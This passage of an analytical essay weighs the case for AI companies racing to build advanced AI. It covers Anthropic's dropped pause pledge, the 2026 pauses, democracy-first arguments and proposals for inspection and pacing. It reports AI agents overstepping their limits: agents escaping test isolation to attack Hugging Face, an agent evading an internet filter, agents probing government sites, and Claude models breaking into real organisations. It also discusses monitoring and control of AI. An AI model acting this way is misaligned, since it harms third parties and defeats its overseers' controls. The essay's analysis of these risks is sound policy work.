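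A defender can reply that m is not available. If somebody will get a decisive lead whatever anyone does, only g and r are left to compare, and the developer should try to win if it is the better of the two. This is a fair reply, but it requires much more than premise 1, that somebody will build advanced AI. The defender must also show that governments and rival companies could not keep the first builder in check. But in that case no one could restrain the developer if it won, so nearly everything would depend on how good it is.

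Handing the project to a government would not remove the problem. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively favours a government-led project if the first project might grow into a world government, because company rules were not designed for political power. By default, a private project's AI would answer to the company's chief executive, or to a board that he might outwit. But most of the risk in Forethought's later estimates involves heads of government, who already command armies. These positions are compatible, because a state may be more likely to seize power even if a company is less suited to rule. Together, they suggest that neither would be an obviously safe winner.

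A middle position is that the leader gains enough time to be useful but too little to dominate. A company six months ahead could spend three months on testing and still release first. This is probably the most attractive form of premise 2 for a developer that stresses safety, but it requires the company to know how far ahead it is and to give up half its lead while competitors are gaining on it.

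Governments could also lower d by keeping several companies level, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outside inspectors checking both. A developer that races because it fears a rival's decisive lead has good reason to support such rules, since they would make it harder for the rival to get one, though they would make it equally hard for the developer.

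## The third premise: better us than them

If the first builder of advanced AI could override everyone else, it would matter a great deal who built it first. Premise 3 is that a particular developer would use that position better than its likely rivals. People make this claim about particular companies and about democratic countries. The evidence about companies comes mostly from how they behave when caution puts them at a disadvantage. The argument about countries depends more on what a race would do to the country that won it.

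### What the companies promise

Anthropic said in 2023 that its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, but that they "aren't confident it will go well". *Claude's Constitution* describes the company's decision to build AI anyway as a "calculated bet" that it is better for careful developers to lead.

OpenAI made a similar case at its launch in December 2015. It said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build superintelligence well. In the spring of that year, he had argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe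 out people, because they are an interesting part of it.

Anthropic claims to be careful, OpenAI claimed to be unselfish, and Musk claims his AI will seek the truth. Each claim could be true, but premise 3 requires comparing developers on all of these virtues and others. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called kouteiheika responded to the "calculated bet" passage by saying the real risk was a technology "monopolized by the rich and powerful". By that standard, a Chinese company that gives its models away might do better than all three.

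### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

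Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

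Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation. Its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. American politics had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged that defending a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

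Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers the situation likely. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

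The pledge was never absolute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how an exception for rivals' behaviour grew:

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses | It may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic pauses | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
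| February 2026 | Anthropic has no duty to pause | It adopts the strongest safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the rewrite he led. He says Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he admits that readers could easily think it was binding itself.

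The timing is awkward for Anthropic, which dropped a safety requirement just as it was about to matter. Under the old policy, the company had to make a detailed safety case once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, so the public would still get some information about them.

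Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. A threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a reason to deny having reached it, and they had doubted that Anthropic would stop. They prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It has since said that it remains free to pause, and has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of those reports. But Williams and Freund also think a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act.

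The new reasoning also shows that premise 3 requires only that Anthropic be safer than its rival. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic leads with all the safeguards it would like, 20 per cent if it leads with weaker ones, and 30 per cent if a rival leads. If Anthropic would lose the lead by keeping full safeguards, it does better to weaken them, since 20 is less than 30. The same reasoning would justify weakening them until the risk reached 29 per cent, almost three times the risk with full safeguards. If the rival reasons the same way about Anthropic, neither has a minimum standard like the one the pledge to pause had set, at least on paper.

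*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's claim that Anthropic had retreated before. The critic says its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and that it then released Claude 3 Opus, which advanced the frontier. The claim concerns private assurances, so it is weaker evidence than a published pledge. But thezvi found a similar shift in Anthropic's prospectus, where he thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Any company tries to reassure investors, but Anthropic had asked the public to trust it because it took the danger seriously.

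### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work in 2026. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then took a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

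On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported that, by the end of the month, OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

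Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A pause after an accident is weaker evidence of good character than a pause before one, because nearly any company would stop. A careless developer also wants to find the fault, keep its customers and placate regulators. Suppose that a careful company would pause after such an accident 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 80 per cent. An observer who thought the two equally likely at first, and then saw a pause, should put the chance that the company is careful at:

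0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 per cent

Suppose nothing has gone wrong yet, but a test result looks worrying. A careful company might pause 40 per cent of the time and a careless one 5 per cent. If the company was equally likely to be either, a pause would raise the chance that it is careful from 50 per cent to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89 per cent. Restraint before an accident is also the only kind that helps if the first accident is a catastrophe.

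OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive of these, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model. The decision was probably expensive, since Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best product available, at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. But OpenAI made the decision after two months of embarrassing incidents, while a senator was investigating the company, and it might have chosen differently without that pressure.

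Before ChatGPT's success set off the present rush, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to delay releasing a model. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and that November OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won the mass market. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

The 2026 pauses also count against Kaplan's view that stopping would help nobody. OpenAI delayed its largest run for weeks, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reportedly told investors that its growth had picked up. It kept its place at the frontier despite the short pause. The old pledge could have required a much longer pause, which nobody has tested.

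### The case for democracies first

Amodei made the argument about countries in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by building quickly, securing its supply of chips and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for supporting the coalition. Altman had written in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the choice was between AI led by the United States and its allies and authoritarian AI, with no third option.

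Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argued that winning would make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could use part of that lead to work on alignment, which means making AI do what its makers intend. In his view, the United States could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

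The claim about values is hard to dismiss, because democratic leaders face elections, independent courts and a free press, while a dictator with a decisive lead might never lose power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not deny that a democratic winner might be better, but they argue that a race would make victory much less valuable, even to the winner.

They list five ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

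- misaligned AI takes power;
- people misuse AI that obeys them;
- a country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI;
- repeated shocks break down the systems that society depends on;
- people gradually hand control to AI because their competitors are doing so.

Solving alignment directly addresses only the danger of misaligned AI. If each of the five dangers had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the total risk would be 23 per cent, and removing misalignment would lower it only to 19 per cent. The other dangers require laws, treaties and stronger institutions, which take time, especially in a democracy, where legislators and the public have to debate them. A race leaves less time for debate and encourages secrecy, so the public knows less about what it is debating. A democracy that hurries therefore weakens some of the habits that make it better for a democracy to win.

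Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that advanced models help. But if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation, perhaps six months instead of a year. Testing also helps little if it shows that a model is dangerous but the developer can't stop without falling behind. Much the same problem led Anthropic to drop its pledge.

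Rendall and colleagues add that a race could lead to war, because a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack first. Taiwan is a possible flashpoint, since China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But they argue that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that few would bomb a nuclear power's data centres over a computer program. The danger rises, however, if leaders come to believe that the winner will dominate, so justifying a race by warning of that outcome also gives the other side a reason to fear losing.

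They are also sceptical of Aschenbrenner's plan for a "healthy lead". It requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

The best answer to these critics is that democracies could lengthen their lead without going faster. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and limits on chip exports widen the gap to a year. The Americans could then spend six more months on testing and still be first. This is safer than rushing, but it works only if the American companies also stop racing one another. If OpenAI is two months ahead of Anthropic, it can spend only two months on extra testing before Anthropic catches up, even with a year's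 lead over China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would prefer an agreement that gives neither side a reason to race. In their final set of payoffs, the expected benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. If p is the chance that the rival races, then:

- holding back is worth 5 − 5p
- racing is worth 3 − 2p

Holding back is better if p is below two-thirds. This result depends heavily on the 5. Someone who expects both governments to cheat should keep the 3, which favours racing. Cheating would be fairly hard at first, because inspectors can find large data centres, but it would get easier as better methods let developers train advanced AI on less hardware.

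### A company's win and a country's

If an American company wins with a modest lead, Congress can still tax it, regulate it or break it up, and journalists can investigate it with much less fear than they could in China. That would be a real advantage over a Chinese victory. But a company that could override the Chinese state could presumably override the American one too. The argument that its victory would be a win for democracy therefore requires a lead large enough to beat China but small enough that the US government can still control the company.

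Government control would not settle the matter either. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower "internal dictators". About 96 per cent of people live outside the United States, and a voter in India or Germany has no more say over an American company than over a Chinese one, unless Amodei's coalition shares control among its members.

Anthropic recognises part of the danger in its own policy. It recommends that, once AI can do the work of a top research team, developers stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how the AI is used. But it won't promise to follow this recommendation if other developers don't. Rivals' behaviour is a poor excuse, because a company can restrain its own chief executive whatever its competitors do. Anthropic does, however, plan to log all its critical development work and have AI search the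 logs for suspicious conduct by insiders.

Competition has also softened Anthropic's stand against authoritarian governments. In a July 2025 staff memo published by Wired, Amodei said that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without their money. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September. Buying shares did not give Qatar control of Claude, but as in the decision about the pause, Anthropic lowered a standard to stay in a race it had joined because of its standards.

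### Judging one's own case

Much of the evidence that a developer would use great power well comes from the developer. If each of the five leading American developers were 80 per cent sure that it was the best of them, at most one of the five, or 20 per cent, could be right, even if all were sincere. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported a similar pattern among a group of American drivers, 93 per cent of whom placed themselves in the more skilful half.

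AI founders may judge one another less accurately than drivers do, because they often started their companies out of distrust of the existing ones. They also know their own intentions but see only their rivals' actions.

Outsiders can make a fairer comparison. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade seven developers on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. This gives some support to both the company and the country versions of premise 3. But no company got more than a D for planning how to keep superhuman AI under control, and that planning matters most if the winner gains lasting power. The panel also gave these grades before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

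Even good judges can produce a bad result if each of them can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that five developers independently assess a dangerous project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

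Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, and their errors are independent. If any of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is 41 per cent. Requiring approval from three of the five would reduce that chance to 0.9 per cent. Giving every developer a veto would reduce it further, but if each also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous, they would block 41 per cent of safe projects. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. In that case, the chance that somebody acting alone goes ahead with a dangerous project lies between 10 and 41 per cent.

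One remedy is for each developer to treat the others' restraint as evidence. If four equally competent developers have looked at a project and refused, a fifth who wants to go ahead has probably missed something. In a race nobody refuses, so developers don't get this evidence. The others' decision to go ahead isn't a reliable sign of safety either, since each may be going ahead only because the rest are.

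A careful developer that joins the race does not lift the curse, because its caution cannot stop anyone else. It can help by sharing safety methods that its rivals want to use. If each of five developers had an independent 10 per cent chance of solving alignment and would share the answer, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all five got it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side gained from the other's accidents. A developer that really is better than its rivals can help the public in this way without winning the race.

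## The fourth premise: only concentrated private control can win

Suppose that one developer really is safer than its rivals. The people who run it could still give up control without losing the race, if the same staff and computers went on working for different owners or under outside supervision. Premise 4 denies this. It holds that winning takes money and speed that only concentrated private control supplies, which combines three claims:

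- advanced AI takes a great deal of capital;
- the capital has to be private;
- the people who raise it have to keep control.

The claim about capital is sound. Belfield (2024) thought that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The data centre would need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up could raise that alone. Defenders of premise 4 conclude that the field should be left to private companies, but Belfield sees the cost as a reason for governments to join in.

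Governments could afford to spend as much as a leading AI company. Anthropic must pay about half of its $900.9 billion of commitments before the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so 1.6 per cent of its budget would cover the same bill. Congress might well refuse, but that would be a political choice. Some of Anthropic's funding is already public money, since Qatar's state investment fund has bought shares in the company.

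The claim about control is the weakest of the three, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to give its founders extra votes to raise its first billions. Anthropic's F and T shares give their holders votes but no stake in the company's value, and a public body could hold similar shares.

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so a regulator could review a training plan while the company waited for its chips without delaying anything. A review that began only after training would cause delay, so defenders of private control have a stronger argument in that case when they say that a founder decides faster than a committee.

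### Six other arrangements

Other arrangements could pay for frontier AI, spread it more widely or supervise the companies that build it.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Who would decide | Speed | Safety | Danger of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The state merges the leading developers | The head of government and officials | Pooled chips, more bureaucracy | No domestic race, perhaps a fiercer one abroad | Very high: the army and the best AI have one master |
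| Allied partnership | Several states and companies fund shared facilities | Member governments, by vote | Slow to set up | Common security and inspection | High, but members can check one another |
| Open weights and public compute | Developers publish parameters, and the public pays for researchers' machines | Whoever runs the model | Methods spread fast, but budgets are smaller | More people find faults, and more people can misuse the model | Low, though owners of many chips keep an advantage |
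| Competition law | Agencies and courts block mergers or split companies | Judges and officials, then the separate companies | Rivals keep racing | More competitors may mean more haste | Lower between companies, unchanged inside them |
| Public shareholding | A public fund owns part of each developer | Depends on the votes its shares carry | Little change | Depends on how the fund votes | The state both owns and regulates |
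| Binding audits | Private developers build, and outsiders inspect | An authority that can stop training or release | Some delay at each check | A common minimum standard | The authority may favour established companies |

### One national project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a merged Western project with several separate ones. They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, as the models of races with fewer competitors also predict. But they think the gain is smaller than it looks, because regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies, and competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

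Merging American AI companies into one government project could help or hurt in a race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead, and the project could spend the extra time on safety. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or trying harder to steal the American model. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause when a pause was most useful.

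Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get help from the intelligence agencies, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect from spies.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor to make it sell its best systems, so everyone else might have to rely on much weaker AI. Fewer independent experts would be able to uncover a secret loyalty in its models. It would also work closely with the White House, whereas several companies would have to share the government's attention and would stay more independent.

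Designers could limit some of this, for example by having the project do only the first and most expensive stage of training and leaving private companies to adapt the model and compete for customers. But Forethought points out that these limits would be a matter of policy, which a powerful enough project could drop. A company in a competitive market, by contrast, keeps selling because it would lose business if it stopped. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain and caution readers against being confident of the benefits.

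### How many projects are safest

Having more developers makes it harder for one of them to seize power, but it also creates more chances for an accident. Suppose that each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Suppose also that a sole project has a 20 per cent chance of letting somebody seize power, and that this falls to 10 per cent with two projects, 4 per cent with five, and so on. With n projects, the chance of at least one of these disasters is:

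1 − 0.95ⁿ × (1 − 0.2 ÷ n)

The total risk is 24 per cent with one project, 19 per cent with two, 20 per cent with three and 26 per cent with five, so two is safest. If inspections cut each project's risk of an accident from 5 to 2 per cent, the totals become 22, 14, 12 and 13 per cent, and three is safest. Good supervision therefore makes it less dangerous to spread power among more developers.

The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the extra haste that competitors cause, which would favour fewer projects. It also treats every project as equally trustworthy. Still, if both accidents and seizures of power are a concern, the best number of projects may lie somewhere between one and as many as possible.

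### A partnership between allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would train frontier models at heavily guarded shared sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining private projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one state or by large technology companies.

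An international agency would inspect large data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Countries that refused inspection would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. The sensitive nuclear goods that governments already control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But if better methods let developers train frontier models on far fewer chips, withholding chips would no longer be much of a threat.

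Researchers at Forethought have discussed Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the votes, but it needed partners with another 12.5 per cent to pass important decisions. Intelsat had its first satellite in orbit by April 1965. A partnership can therefore move fast when one member already has the money and the technology. That member will probably also demand most of the votes, so its partners might be able to block its plans but not pass their own.

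Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the advantages and drawbacks of such a project, describes a preferred version, and tentatively concludes that one is feasible and desirable. But Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. Companies that hope to automate most of their research within a year or two could do so before such an institution exists.

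### Open models, competition law and public shares

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects to private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed it had the right to make that decision. He calls for a research commons, in which universities and other institutions would share frontier-scale computers paid for by the public and philanthropists.

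He concedes that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, so it would be unlikely to win a race. The commons could still train experts who do not depend on those companies and can check their claims. This is a good reason to fund it even if premise 4 is right about who will build the most capable models.

Open-weight release spreads power more widely, but nobody can undo it. A developer can withdraw a model it sells if it discovers a dangerous ability, but it can't recall parameters that thousands of people have copied. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. And free parameters don't give everyone equal power, because a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies than a university with 100.

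Competition law can stop developers from merging, or make a cloud company sell its stake in one of them, but it does much less to limit founders' voting power. A court can also open up a monopoly without breaking it up. In 1956 AT&T, which ran most American telephones, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, nearly all of them for free. A similar order could make a dominant AI developer share safety methods or sell access to a model it keeps for itself.

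Public shareholding would give taxpayers part of the profits, but not necessarily any control. When the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Norway's state owns 67 per cent of the listed oil company Equinor and can outvote all other shareholders combined. But a government with a large stake in a developer would gain from its success, and might therefore regulate it less strictly.

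### The proposal to slow down together

If the leading developers slowed down together, none of them would need to win quickly. Employees of AI companies took up this idea in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Amodei adopted the title phrase in his September essay and linked to the letter.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wrote that studying them then would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something useful to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

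His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should also set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation.

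He called some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and competition law is one reason. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled against the society and rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers that agreed to delay their models could face the same objection, though a shared testing standard would be easier to defend. Congress could remove the problem by exempting safety agreements or by setting the limits itself.

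### What the companies did alone

According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would be a poor substitute for slowing research, because it would make the companies even more powerful relative to the public.

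On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

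This delay is better evidence of Anthropic's caution than a pause after an accident would be, because no accident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were two months ahead, six weeks would use up about 70 per cent of its lead. But Anthropic kept doing smaller research projects, and nobody outside the company can tell whether chips or staff would have been ready in November.

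To give people time to study each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training it before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The legal version, unlike Anthropic's voluntary one, would therefore come close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The real delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because a company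 could continue its research with older models during each wait.

Anthropic made most further restraint conditional on its competitors doing the same. Thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that it will admit evaluators even if other companies don't, but that other forms of pacing must cover the whole industry. The six-week delay, which Amodei announced 11 days after the company's shares began trading, goes somewhat further than that. But six weeks is a small concession for a company that tells investors it must achieve recursive self-improvement to keep up.

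### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes them as preferring a market in which many companies succeed, rather than "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

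OpenAI would measure the thresholds partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gives to each correct next word, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of p

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives every correct word a probability of one half, so lower is better. Unlike a score on a fixed list of questions, perplexity can keep improving for a long time. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

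Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures and says its September pause was costly. Its larger proposal still depends on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei's depends on law.

### Why slowing down needs inspectors

OpenAI argues that a developer that slows alone can't know whether the others are slowing too. Outside evaluators could help with this. In the two-developer game with v at 0.5, a developer should be careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent sure. If evaluators would catch three out of four careless rivals and never accuse a careful one, a clean report raises its confidence to:

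0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80 per cent

That is enough for the developer to slow down. If the evaluators would catch only one careless rival in four, a clean report raises the developer's confidence that its rival is careful to just 57 per cent, and it should still hurry. Voluntary slowing can therefore work only if the inspections are good enough. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the companies are giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

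China is harder to include. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rule that slowed only American companies by 12 to 18 months could use up that lead, although Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft and copying of American models. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from governing AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The restrictions that would make it safe for Americans to slow down may therefore make a global agreement harder to reach.

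### The White House accord and a possible law

The White House accord of 29 September dealt with inspection but not with speed. Six executives signed it: Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promised four layers of control:

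- monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, so companies can choose both. The board committee's independence also depends on who elects it, and at Meta and SpaceX, the founder being checked can choose most or all of the directors.

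The accord does allow for stronger measures. According to its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Six developers and suppliers have already accepted outside audits in principle, which will make it harder for them to call such audits impossible.

Amodei's proposed law would turn voluntary checks into binding ones. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they sold it. Public agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release. The power over training and internal use matters most for premise 4, because a company could otherwise build a decisive lead with a model it never sold.

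Thezvi supports the proposals but worries that companies could satisfy auditors on paper without becoming much safer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that established companies would help write the rules and "close the club behind them", and that nobody would control the regulator. Limiting the law to companies at or near the frontier would spare most start-ups, but not the few that might challenge the leaders. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, and Amodei would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. The industry could still capture the regulator, but the regulator would have no AI system of its own to use to seize power.

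The politics of a slowdown remain uncertain. Trump has rejected one, and although Democrats will control the next Congress, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Amodei opposes a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

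### What a race rules out

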